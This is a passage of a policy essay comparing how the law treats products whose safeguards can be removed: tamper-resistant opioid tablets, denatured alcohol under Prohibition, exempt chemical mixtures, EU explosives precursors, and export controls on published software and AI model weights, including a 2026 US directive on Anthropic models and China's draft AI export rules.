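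In February 2012 Endo released a crush-resistant version of Opana ER. Use of the drug soon fell back to its earlier level, and heroin deaths began to climb faster in the states that had used it most. Graham and colleagues argue that heroin deaths rose in two waves, one after each new tablet. In their simulation of what would have happened if nobody had switched to Opana ER, heroin deaths rose by 231 percent between 2009 and 2016 instead of 343 percent, and prescription opioid deaths rose by 3 percent instead of 41 percent.

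The simulation probably attributes too many deaths to Opana ER. In the states that had used it heavily, prescription opioid deaths kept rising until 2016, long after use of the drug had dropped, so part of the estimate may reflect something else about those states. The evidence that people switched to Opana ER is much stronger than the evidence about how many deaths the switch caused.

The FDA approved Endo's new tablet for sale but refused it an abuse-deterrent label, because the data did not show that it would meaningfully reduce abuse. The tablet then led users to shift from snorting the drug to injecting it, which spreads infections. The FDA (2017) linked these injections to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C and to cases of a serious blood disorder. In March 2017 its outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the benefits of the tablet no longer outweighed its risks, and on June 8 the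 agency asked Endo to withdraw it. The FDA had never before tried to remove an opioid painkiller from the market because of the public health consequences of abuse. Endo agreed in July, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*.

The FDA's review had correctly found the safeguard inadequate five years earlier. But the agency used that finding only to decide what wording to allow on the label, and the tablet stayed on sale.

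### Other causes and missing evidence

A crackdown on pain clinics also pushed people towards heroin. In 2009 Florida received a quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments, and by 2010 it had more than 900 pain clinics, many of them "pill mills" that supplied opioids with little medical supervision. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a clinical review, emphasises the crackdown on such clinics and says only that the new OxyContin tablet may also have been a factor.

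The timing is evidence against the crackdown being the main cause, because most of Florida's measures took effect in the second half of 2011. Evans and colleagues also found that by the end of 2014 heroin deaths had risen 3.5-fold even in states whose residents seldom used the Florida clinics, and 4.5-fold in states whose residents did use them. They conclude that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the second group.

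*The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* reports that other researchers date the move to heroin to before 2010, and it describes the evidence on what caused the move as limited and mixed. Alpert and colleagues also found a slight rise in heroin deaths from 2007. An existing trend could explain some of the later deaths, but not the sudden change of pace in 2010.

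The effect on new users is harder to determine. Wolff and colleagues studied only people who had misused painkillers before the switch, so their sample cannot show how many others never started. Powell and Pacula found that the number of people entering heroin treatment for the first time rose faster in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common before the switch. That is discouraging, but a person's first treatment may come years after their first use.

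The comparisons between states also cannot show what would have happened if Purdue had kept selling the old tablet. Graham and colleagues point out that misuse of OxyContin was still growing in most of the country before the switch. Without the switch, more people might have become dependent, and some of them might later have moved to heroin. Deaths among people addicted to heroin come on average five to ten years after they start using, so any lives saved this way would have appeared late in the data, when fentanyl was pushing the death rate up.

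## Denatured alcohol and exempt chemical mixtures

OxyContin remained subject to all the same legal duties after Purdue made the tablet harder to crush, but adding a safeguard to industrial alcohol brings much more legal relief. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is also a solvent, a fuel and an industrial raw material. The United States taxes it at $13.50 per proof gallon, a gallon that is half alcohol. Distillers can supply it to industry tax-free by denaturing it, which means adding chemicals that make it unfit to drink.

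### Two classes of denatured alcohol

The Alcohol and Tobacco Tax and Trade Bureau's *Reclassification of Specially Denatured Spirits and Completely Denatured Alcohol Formulas* (2016) describes two classes of denatured alcohol. Completely denatured alcohol tastes worse than specially denatured spirits, and drinkable alcohol is harder to separate from it. The bureau therefore sees it as a smaller threat to tax revenue and regulates it much more lightly.

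| | Completely denatured alcohol | Specially denatured spirits |
|---|---|---|
| Permit to deal in it or use it | None | Required |
| Permitted uses | Almost any except internal human use (one formula is for fuel only) | Only the uses listed for each formula |
| Records | Only if the bureau asks for them | Required, along with invoices |
| Reports | None | Yearly from users; from dealers on request |
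| Products made with it | Generally unregulated | The bureau must approve the product or publish a standard formula for it |

The more strictly regulated class exists because many firms can't use thoroughly spoiled alcohol. Perfume and shampoo makers need additives that customers will tolerate on their skin, and these milder additives tend to be easier to remove. Permits and records are supposed to make up for the weaker safeguard.

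In 2016 the bureau moved two formulas from the special class to the complete class because separating the additive from the alcohol would be very difficult. It also allowed permit holders to make many products from 15 other special formulas without individual approval, provided the finished product contains enough other ingredients to keep anyone from reclaiming the alcohol for drinking. Firms had filed 1,163 applications for product approval in the previous fiscal year, so the change was likely to save work for both firms and the bureau.

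Videojet, which makes printing inks, asked the bureau to consider labels when it decides whether a liquid is fit to drink, since a label can warn that the contents are poisonous. The bureau refused because a seller could then avoid the tax by labelling drinkable spirits as industrial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution and Use of Denatured Alcohol and Rum*, only the liquid's composition matters. A liquid is fit to drink if a normal person could drink it as it is, or after diluting it with water to 15 percent alcohol.

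The lighter duties apply only while the additives stay in the alcohol. Anyone who recovers completely denatured alcohol for reuse without all of its original additives needs a permit. Anyone who makes, sells or uses denatured alcohol in breach of the rules owes the full spirits tax on it. Selling a product that contains denatured spirits as a drink can also bring a fine of up to $10,000 and five years in prison. A distiller that followed the formula has met its obligations, so most of the legal risk passes to whoever removes the additives.

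### How the additives failed under Prohibition

Congress first exempted denatured alcohol from the spirits tax in 1906, when the additives were needed only to protect tax revenue. Preventing people from drinking industrial alcohol became much harder in 1920, when Prohibition outlawed most drinkable alcohol but millions of Americans still wanted to drink. Industry still needed ethanol, and legitimate production roughly tripled between 1906 and 1929.

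Bootleggers obtained industrial alcohol and hired chemists to remove the additives. Snopes, a fact-checking site, reports that they paid these chemists far more than the government paid its own. According to The Saturday Evening Post's *Would the Government Deliberately Poison 10,000 Prohibition Violators?* (2019), diverted industrial alcohol was the country's main source of illegal liquor by the mid-1920s.

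The fullest official account is *Enforcement* (1931), a chapter in the report of the Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover appointed to study law enforcement. The commission conceded that no additive's effect was completely irreversible. A skilled chemist could recover alcohol from almost any mixture, and bootleggers made enough money to pay for the equipment.

Most of the diverted alcohol came from the specially denatured class, even though this was the class that required permits and records. Its additives were easier to remove, and inspectors could rarely trace the alcohol past the first buyer. Independent denaturing plants were another large source of diverted alcohol, and the commission thought few of them were genuine businesses. Commissioner Monte Lemann, whose separate statement is in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy, noted that officials doubted that the law let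 them examine the records of people who bought goods made with specially denatured alcohol. A front company could therefore hide where the alcohol went by claiming to buy such goods.

This somewhat supports how the law divided the two classes. The alcohol that was harder to purify was apparently diverted less, even with almost no supervision, while permits never fully made up for the weaker additives in the other class. The comparison is rough because the commission gave only overall estimates of diversion, and bootleggers would have gone for the alcohol that was easier to purify as long as they could get it.

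The Director of Prohibition estimated that a total of 9 million proof gallons were diverted in the year to June 1930, while a statistician estimated 15 million. The commission called all such figures largely conjectural, but it was fairly sure that diversion had fallen since its peak in 1926.

Better control of permits explained part of the fall. The rest came from bootleggers switching to liquor distilled from scratch, which they had learned to make well and cheaply. Federal agents seized six times as many illegal stills in 1929 as in 1913, and the commission judged that illegal distilling had become the main source of supply.

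### The turn to stronger poisons

The Treasury could make alcohol undrinkable by adding something foul-tasting or something dangerous. It often used wood alcohol (methanol), which can blind or kill. Methanol has no distinctive smell and tastes much like ordinary alcohol, so drinkers don't notice the difference at first. In 1923, the chief chemist of the government's prohibition unit admitted that only a skilled chemist with a good laboratory could detect it, according to The Saturday Evening Post.

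Methanol was therefore a poor deterrent. It could deter only people who already knew it might be in the bottle and were frightened enough to stop drinking, whereas the atropine in diphenoxylate tablets makes a person who takes too many feel unwell for a few hours.

Accounts of what the Treasury did next conflict. According to *Poisonous Liquor* (1926), a wire report in the Waimate Daily Advertiser, Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon announced on December 30, 1926, after a wave of deaths in New York, that the government would replace the poisonous additive with a nauseating but harmless one. But *The History of Poisoned Alcohol Includes an Unlikely Culprit* (Rothman, 2015) describes a new formula introduced in 1927 that made the alcohol twice as poisonous. Prohibition Commissioner James Doran then reported for fiscal 1927 that the government had tried to eliminate poison from alcohol, according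 to Time magazine.

According to a later report in Time, the government had stopped using deadly poisons two years earlier but was returning to wood alcohol in one formula because bootleggers had learned to remove the milder additives. Chemists at the prohibition unit explained that this formula was meant only for makers of varnish and lacquer. Seymour Lowman, the Assistant Secretary of the Treasury in charge of Prohibition, called the change "a last resource".

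These reports may describe different formulas, since the Treasury could make one less poisonous while making another more so. Either way, they don't show that the government steadily added more poison until Prohibition ended. They do show that officials kept returning to methanol because they thought it was harder to remove.

Around 1930 the Treasury adopted a nauseating additive made from a petroleum by-product. According to Time, Doran was confident that nobody could separate it from the alcohol. Both supporters and opponents of Prohibition welcomed it, although Congressman Fiorello La Guardia, who opposed Prohibition, called it "but one concession". If Doran was right, a nonlethal safeguard could be hard to remove, and the earlier choice between weak additives and deadly ones was partly due to the limits of chemistry at the time.

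### Counting the deaths

Bootleggers could make denatured alcohol sellable much more easily than they could remove enough of the additives to make it safe. According to the Saturday Evening Post, 98 percent of the 480,000 gallons of illegal liquor that the authorities seized in New York in 1926 still contained poisonous additives. Bootleggers usually diluted what they sold, which only reduced the danger.

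At Christmas that year, dozens of poisoned drinkers arrived at New York's Bellevue Hospital. US Deadly Events' *Fed. Gov. poisoned methanol and industrial alcohol* reports 11 to 23 deaths in the city between December 25 and 27.

The yearly totals are harder to establish. The Saturday Evening Post gives 400 deaths from adulterated alcohol for 1926 and 700 for 1927, but a news report reproduced by US Deadly Events shows that the 700 figure came from New York City's Department of Health and covered only the city. According to Hoosier State Chronicles' *The Rotgut Record*, an Indiana newspaper estimated in 1922 that wood alcohol was killing 260 Americans a year. That estimate is probably too low, but the contrast suggests a large increase in deaths over the decade.

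Modern accounts often say that the government's policy killed 10,000 people. In Slate, the science journalist Deborah Blum wrote that the programme had killed at least 10,000 "by some estimates". The Saturday Evening Post traced the number to Edward Behr's book *Prohibition* and found that nobody seemed to know how it had been calculated. New York's count for 1927 makes a national total in the thousands plausible but doesn't confirm the figure of 10,000.

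The deaths also had more than one cause. In 1928, 33 people died in Manhattan in three days, most of them from wood alcohol. Time's *No Beverage* attributes the deaths to street sellers who had suddenly switched from pure alcohol to wood alcohol in a cheap drink known as "smoke", rather than to a chemist's failure to remove an additive. Two weeks before Prohibition began, a court in Indiana had already jailed a woman for possessing wood alcohol that she was allegedly selling as a drink. A count of all wood alcohol deaths therefore overstates the number that denaturing caused.

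Another safeguard of the period failed because manufacturers faked it. Jamaica ginger was a patent medicine containing up to 95 percent alcohol, and the government required bottles sold without a prescription to contain a lot of bitter ginger extract to discourage drinking. Some makers replaced the extract with an industrial plasticiser that looked similar and was easier to swallow. It damaged the nerves and left many drinkers paralysed or with a permanent limp. *Americans knew their booze was poisoned—and drank it anyway* (Ravenna, 2025) gives estimates of 50,000 to 100,000 people affected. The government had tied the lighter rules to an ingredient that makers could replace with a lookalike.

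### The dispute over blame

Charles Norris, New York City's chief medical examiner, held the government morally but not legally responsible for the deaths. He argued that officials kept adding the poison even though they knew it wasn't stopping people from drinking.

Wayne Wheeler of the Anti-Saloon League, the main lobby for Prohibition, blamed the drinkers. He said that anyone who drank industrial alcohol was "a deliberate suicide" and that the government had no duty to supply drinkable alcohol when the Constitution banned it. His argument depends on drinkers knowing what they were taking. But according to the Saturday Evening Post, the League had pressed for the poison and lobbied to remove the "poison" warning from containers. If so, Wheeler was blaming people for ignoring a danger his own organisation had helped to hide.

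Senator Edward Edwards of New Jersey called the policy "legalized murder". Time reported that the Senate adopted his resolution asking Mellon what part the League had played in choosing the additives. The Treasury Department replied with *Denaturization of industrial alcohol* (1927), which contains the relevant laws, regulations and formulas, and a September 1926 report by the head of the department's technical division. In 1928 a federal grand jury cleared the federal government, reasoning that wood alcohol was a recognised poison and that its sale was a matter for the states.

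Some officials seemed untroubled by the deaths. Rothman quotes Lowman as saying that drinkers on the fringes of society were "dying off fast from poison 'hooch'" and that if a sober America resulted, "a good job will have been done".

Historians and journalists still disagree about how to divide the blame. Zach Jensen of the Mob Museum in Las Vegas told Ravenna he mostly blames the bootleggers, who sold poisonous alcohol as if it were legitimate, though he doesn't fully excuse the government. Blum thinks officials weren't trying to kill anyone but eventually knew they were doing so and didn't stop. Her view fits the record best. Norris publicly told the Treasury in 1926 what was happening, and officials defended the policy afterwards, but nothing in these accounts shows they adopted it in order to kill. The policy mainly harmed poorer drinkers, since richer ones could get medicinal whiskey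 by prescription or take a cruise outside American waters.

### The legal test for chemical mixtures

American law on the chemicals used to make illegal drugs also places lighter duties on products that are hard to convert to that use. A company that sells one of these "listed" chemicals has to register, keep records and report certain sales. Those duties would be a heavy burden for every shop that stocked a paint or cleaning product containing the chemical.

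The 1988 exemption that traffickers exploited covered chemical mixtures without requiring them to pass any test. The DEA acknowledged in the Federal Register (1998) that the exemption was also broader than the 1988 United Nations drug-trafficking convention allowed. Under the convention, countries may exempt a preparation only if it is compounded so that nobody can easily use the listed substances or recover them "by readily applicable means".

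In 1993, Congress narrowed the American exemption to mixtures specified by regulation. But the DEA continued to treat mixtures as exempt until it published final criteria. The first of these appeared in May 2003, so the loophole stayed open for about ten years after Congress voted to close it.

Under the present test, a mixture is exempt only if it cannot easily be used to make an illegal drug and the listed chemical cannot readily be recovered from it. Both conditions matter because a trafficker might be able to use some mixtures as they are, without recovering the chemical.

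Because the test uses the words "easily" and "readily", the DEA doesn't have to find that recovery is impossible. The Wickersham Commission had already recognised that impossibility was an unrealistic standard for alcohol. The same wording could apply to other products with removable safeguards, including open-weight models. But it leaves a lot to judgement, because the regulation doesn't specify a level of skill, time or money, and a process too difficult for an amateur may be routine for a well-funded criminal group.

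### Concentration limits

The DEA avoids making that judgement for every product by setting concentration limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exempt chemical mixtures* lists a maximum share for each chemical, and a mixture at or below it is automatically exempt. Many of the limits are 20 percent. The limit for iodine is 2.2 percent, and the limit for toluene, a common paint solvent, is 35 percent and applies only to exports. Nineteen entries have no exempt concentration, so even a trace of one of those chemicals subjects the whole mixture to the ordinary duties.

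Companies can easily check these limits, but the limits are only a rough guide to how hard it would be to recover a chemical, because it can be much harder to extract from one mixture than from another with the same concentration. The regulation therefore exempts some categories regardless of concentration, including paints and coatings that are ready for final use and certain antiseptics in which the iodine is part of a larger chemical complex.

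A company can't always escape the rules by diluting a chemical. For several chemicals, a solution in water or another inert liquid doesn't count as a mixture, so the added ingredient has to do more than lower the concentration.

The limits are also open to lobbying and revision. In 1998 the DEA proposed a limit of 2 percent for ephedrine and some related chemicals. Companies objected, and in 2003 the agency wrote in the Federal Register that 2 percent would burden industry heavily and that 5 percent would keep products available without attracting methamphetamine makers. The current table, however, gives no concentration exemption to a mixture containing any amount of ephedrine. The DEA has amended the regulation 18 times since 2003, most recently in April 2026.

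### Applying for an exemption and losing it

A manufacturer whose product is over the limit can still apply for an exemption. The eCFR requires the company to disclose the product's complete composition, describe how its properties differ from those of the listed chemical, and explain how the product meets both parts of the test. Exempted products include laboratory reagents, a dressing for horses' hooves and a cough syrup for babies.

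An exemption covers only one manufacturer's formulation, so a rival selling an identical mixture must apply separately. If the manufacturer changes the recipe beyond the range it declared, or leaves out one of the other ingredients, it must tell the DEA at least 30 days before selling the new version. The agency can then examine whether the change weakens the safeguard. Illegal possession or distribution of a listed chemical remains a crime even when the chemical is in an exempt mixture.

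The DEA can end an exemption when it finds evidence that people have diverted the product to illegal use. It publishes the decision and its effective date, and anyone affected has 60 days to object. If the objections raise significant issues, the agency must suspend an order ending an automatic exemption, but may choose whether to suspend one ending an individual exemption. It can also propose changing the general criteria after only an attempted diversion.

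This power to withdraw exemptions is the main improvement on the 1988 law. The DEA can start with a lenient limit and tighten it if traffickers find a way around it. This depends on someone detecting the diversion, which is harder when exempt sellers don't have to keep the records that would reveal it. It also works better for a product that people use up, because they have to buy more and the new rules cover those later sales.

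### Explosives precursors in the European Union

Some household and garden chemicals can be used to make explosives at home. According to the European Commission, terrorists used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017, and Lyon in 2019. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) uses concentration limits to divide access to these chemicals, known as explosives precursors, into tiers.

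Members of the public may freely buy a restricted chemical up to a set concentration. Above that limit, they may buy, possess or use it only if their country offers licences and they hold one, and only up to a second limit set for each chemical. Hydrogen peroxide, used as a bleach and disinfectant, is unrestricted up to 12 percent and can be licensed up to 35 percent. Some other chemicals cannot be licensed above the first limit.

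Licence applicants must show a legitimate need. The authorities also consider whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store the chemical, and whether a background check raises concerns. Professional users don't need this licence, but the seller must verify their identity and ask what they will use the chemical for.

Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. A transaction might be suspicious because the customer cannot explain the purchase or refuses to show identification. This duty covers more chemicals than the restrictions do, including some that the public can buy at any concentration. The authorities therefore still receive some information about products in the lightest tier, whereas American rules largely free exempt mixtures from reporting.

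The European limits also apply to the buyer. An American mixture qualifies for exemption based on its state when it leaves the factory, and criminal law covers later misuse. Under the EU regulation, a person who legally buys a weak solution and concentrates it at home breaks the law as soon as it passes the limit, even if they have not yet tried to make an explosive. This resembles the American rule that anyone who recovers completely denatured alcohol needs a permit.

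There is little official evidence on results. An earlier regulation, which applied from September 2014, let countries choose a looser system in which sellers simply registered purchases of some stronger products. EPRS (2018), the European Parliament's research service, reported that the Commission's evaluation had confirmed "significant challenges" with the existing system. The 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, ended the registration option and extended the duties of online sellers. Since 2022, member states have had to send the Commission yearly figures on licences, inspections and suspicious transactions.

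Those figures can show how active the authorities are, but not easily how many attacks the limits prevented. A rise in reports might mean that there are more suspicious buyers, or only that shopkeepers are more alert. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) gives February 2, 2026 as the date set by the regulation's evaluation clause, but the Commission apparently hasn't published a full evaluation yet.

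## Export controls that free whatever is published

Chemicals qualify for lighter rules when they are weak or hard to convert to a harmful use. Under American export law, software only has to be public to qualify for lighter rules. People can usually send a published program abroad without a licence, even if a foreign army would find it useful.

### The exclusion for published technology

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technical knowledge, including many items with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and its user. An export can also take place entirely within the United States. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office may have exported it.

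According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export regulations once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. BIS's *§ 734.7 Published* gives examples, such as subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries and unlimited distribution at a conference. Posting on a public website also counts.

The publisher doesn't have to show that the item is harmless, and no official has to approve the release. A company might need a licence to send a foreign customer its secret method for making a machine part, but once the company had printed the method in a magazine, anyone could send it abroad without one.

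The regulation makes exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use to make a gun. The gun files remain controlled even after someone posts them online. American officials can therefore keep a published item under control when they think the danger justifies it, but they have rarely done so.

### Bernstein and the release of encryption

Encryption software scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In the early 1990s, the State Department controlled its export as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm he had developed, called Snuffle. According to an article in Lawfare, the State Department denied him permission to share either the source code or an academic paper describing the algorithm.

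Bernstein sued, and a federal district court held that the First Amendment protected the paper as speech. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. The court held that the source code was also speech, since programmers write it in a language people can read.

The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996 but did not at first extend the exclusion for published material to it. COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001), a handout for research universities, reproduces a rule that kept encryption software under the regulations even when it was publicly available. In 1999 an appeals panel upheld Bernstein's victory two to one, but the court withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed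 its rules before the rehearing, and the court never gave a final answer. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected speech.

According to the Federal Register (2000), the relaxed rule took account, in part, of the "open source" approach to software development. It let people export encryption source code without a licence if they left it unrestricted and charged no fee or royalty for its commercial use. They still had to notify the government or send it a copy of the code by the time of export.

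In 2011 BIS also freed the matching object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. Visual Compliance's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* quotes the agency's reasoning that no regulation restricted making such software public and that any user could download it once it was public, which made controlling it after that point futile.

In 2021, BIS also stopped requiring developers of most public encryption source code to email the government the code's internet address, as *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls Reporting Requirements* explains. Developers must still send the email for "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means secret or proprietary methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* explains that encryption source code is now outside the regulations if it is public and either it uses standard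 cryptography or its developer has sent the email.

Firms that sell closed encryption products face more requirements. BIS's *License Exception ENC* requires them to submit network infrastructure products and several other categories for classification, and to report sales of these products twice a year. The exception also limits which foreign governments may buy some of these products and does not cover sales to embargoed countries.

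Under the current BIS rule, whether source code counts as public no longer depends on whether the developer makes money. Code counts as public even if its owner charges companies that build products with it. The EU AI Act's open-source exceptions are generally narrower on this point.

### Why this tier needs no safeguard

Published encryption hides a criminal's messages as well as it hides a bank's. The legal case for putting it in the lighter tier depends on free speech and on the futility of controlling what everyone already has. Because the government did not free it on the basis of any feature that limits misuse, users cannot undermine that case by removing such a feature.

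Controlling copies of a program is futile once anyone can download it, which is a good reason not to try. But futility doesn't explain why a developer may publish a new program without asking permission, because the public doesn't have it yet. The free-speech argument protects that first release. In 2011, BIS took the freedom to publish for granted and concluded that control after publication was pointless.

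If fine-tuning removes an open-weight model's refusals, the exclusion for published material still applies, because it never depended on those refusals. Anyone who wants to control the model must argue either that weights are not protected speech or that the danger is great enough to restrict them anyway. They must also find a way to act before publication or to control something other than the copies.

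### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule on the spread of advanced AI. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule created a worldwide licence requirement for exports of advanced chips and of the weights of certain closed models. The model controls applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. *The Open Weight Paradox* puts this threshold at roughly double the training computation of the most advanced models at the time, so the controls were aimed mainly at future models.

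King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that the rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models below the threshold. For published weights, the rule referred to the existing definition of "published". A developer could have trained a model far above the threshold and avoided the licence requirement by posting the weights publicly.

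BIS did this because it judged that the best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, and that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* gives the more familiar reason that nobody can contain weights once they are published. BIS's judgement could change as open models improved, but the problem of containing copies would remain.

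Politics may have mattered too. An article in Just Security links the exclusion partly to the intense backlash against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It also argues that export controls on open models would probably be porous and ineffective, and that policymakers should instead assess each model's risk and choose a suitable way to release it.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). That August, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, suggested the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) summarises his position as favouring the export of such models over a ban.

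### The June 2026 directive

Less than a year later, the same administration put export controls on two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. These were the AI company Anthropic's most capable models, and customers could use them only through hosted services. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about them on June 12, 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the company then needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees.

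Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government was concerned about a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

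An article in Lawfare points out that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day, under a licence that lets any business download and run it. Z.ai had probably planned the release before it knew about the directive, so the timing is weak evidence that the directive caused it. Still, customers who lost a closed American model could turn to an open one, though not necessarily one as capable.

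Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House in a letter to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding software flaws but "not uniquely good", and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. If they were right, the directive took a useful tool away from defenders without denying attackers much.

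The restrictions ended in stages. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that a second letter on June 26 made an exception for "certain trusted partners". Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fable returned the next day with added safeguards, but in July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions. The government published none of this in the Federal Register.

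Lawyers doubted that the government had the authority to issue the directive. Commerce often uses letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* treats the breadth of this one as unprecedented. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet restricted foreigners from every country. Commerce also didn't specify in the letter which military uses the models made possible.

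It was also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A foreign customer sends a question to a server in the United States and gets an answer back, but the weights never leave the country. Mayer Brown mentions a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would address remote access directly. Another article in Just Security points out that foreigners may be able to get controlled information through hosted access without holding the weights.

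The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the published exclusion. That argument would have been difficult, because the public could use the models but could not obtain or pass on the weights. It would have been much stronger if Anthropic had published the weights before June 12. The government would then have had less legal power over the models and no practical way to switch them off, even though they would have been more dangerous in the wrong hands.

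### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the list of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 involve AI. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
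- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, safety or use.

As of October 20, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, but four had passed the second. The ranking condition is much vaguer, because the draft doesn't name the rankings that count and organisations often disagree.

The draft has its own version of the published exclusion. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the commerce ministry as saying that the controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. For new open-source releases, the ministry promises "automatic licensing", under which a company could go ahead with exports once it had registered them.

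The American exclusion lets a developer publish software first, and publication then frees it from export controls. Under the Chinese draft, publication also frees the technology, but the developer of a covered model needs a licence to publish. China's government thus accepts that controlling what is already public is futile, without accepting a right to publish. ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives developers a reason to release powerful models before the final rules take effect.

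Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, says that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology exports. For goods, such a licence usually takes ten working days. Colville expects open-source releases to continue largely as before and the government to monitor them more than obstruct them, but notes that officials could later use the same system to delay or block a release. A stricter list bans the export of some technologies, including AI that is highly capable of generating and running malicious code, unless they are already public.

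Early experience fits Colville's expectation. The ministries required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the list was final. Within a week, two leading Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Two successful registrations under a temporary system are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous.

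China would also let foreigners keep using covered models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. But placing a covered model on overseas servers would count as an export, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, though licensing could be automatic if the Chinese provider owns the servers. The proposal is almost the reverse of the June directive, which restricted foreigners' use of models whose weights stayed in the United States.

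The Chinese approach makes more sense if the aim is to keep control of the technology, since a provider can still cut off a hosted customer. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* presents economic leverage as a larger motive than safety. It notes that the draft covers chip designs and other valuable technologies that carry little risk of misuse. Both may be motives, because a state needs advance notice of a release for either purpose. The public consultation ran until November 15.

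### Where export controls can still act

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, which are stages where a government can stop or slow the spread of a technology.

Chips are the most obvious target for export controls, and the Diffusion Rule covered them along with closed weights. Unlike weights, chips cannot be copied over the internet, and a developer needs many of them to train a leading model. But limits on chips do much less to prevent misuse of a finished model, which may need only one processor to run.

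Governments can also control weights that a developer has not yet published. A licence requirement could keep a company from selling a closed model's weights to a hostile state and, combined with good security, might reduce the risk of theft. Controls on hosted access are also technically possible, as the June directive showed, but a provider that cannot identify foreign users may have to cut off all users.

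The last point at which a government can control a model is before publication, when a review can still prevent the first copies from spreading. The Chinese draft requires a licence at that stage for this reason. In the United States, such a licence would require an exception to the published exclusion and would probably face a First Amendment challenge. It would also bind only developers subject to American law, so users might switch to a foreign model.

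### Are weights speech?

The Bernstein ruling helps people who want to publish weights, but the district court relied on the fact that people can read source code, and nobody can read billions of weights that way. The Lawfare article on Bernstein concludes that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights. But unreadability alone doesn't settle the question. The file behind a digital photograph is also a list of numbers that nobody reads, and the First Amendment can protect it because of what people see on the screen.

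In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, so the government generally may not keep a model's answers from them. He also argues that developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's aims and shape its safeguards. For this second argument he relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about how social media companies select and arrange posts.

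These arguments are strongest against rules about which opinions a developer's model may express, and less persuasive against a rule aimed at a model's ability to help someone attack a power station. Courts have sometimes allowed rules aimed at what code does, even when they accept that the code is speech. In 2001, for example, an appeals court recognised a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs as speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted the program's function.

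In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. That seems prudent, since a court could otherwise strike down the whole system years after companies had begun to rely on it.

Courts have developed such protections for other cases where people need official permission to speak. The government must set clear standards for approval, decide promptly and allow a judge to review a refusal. It must also justify the refusal, rather than make the applicant prove a right to speak. The June letter would have done badly by these standards, because the government did not publish it and cited a rule much narrower than the restriction it imposed.

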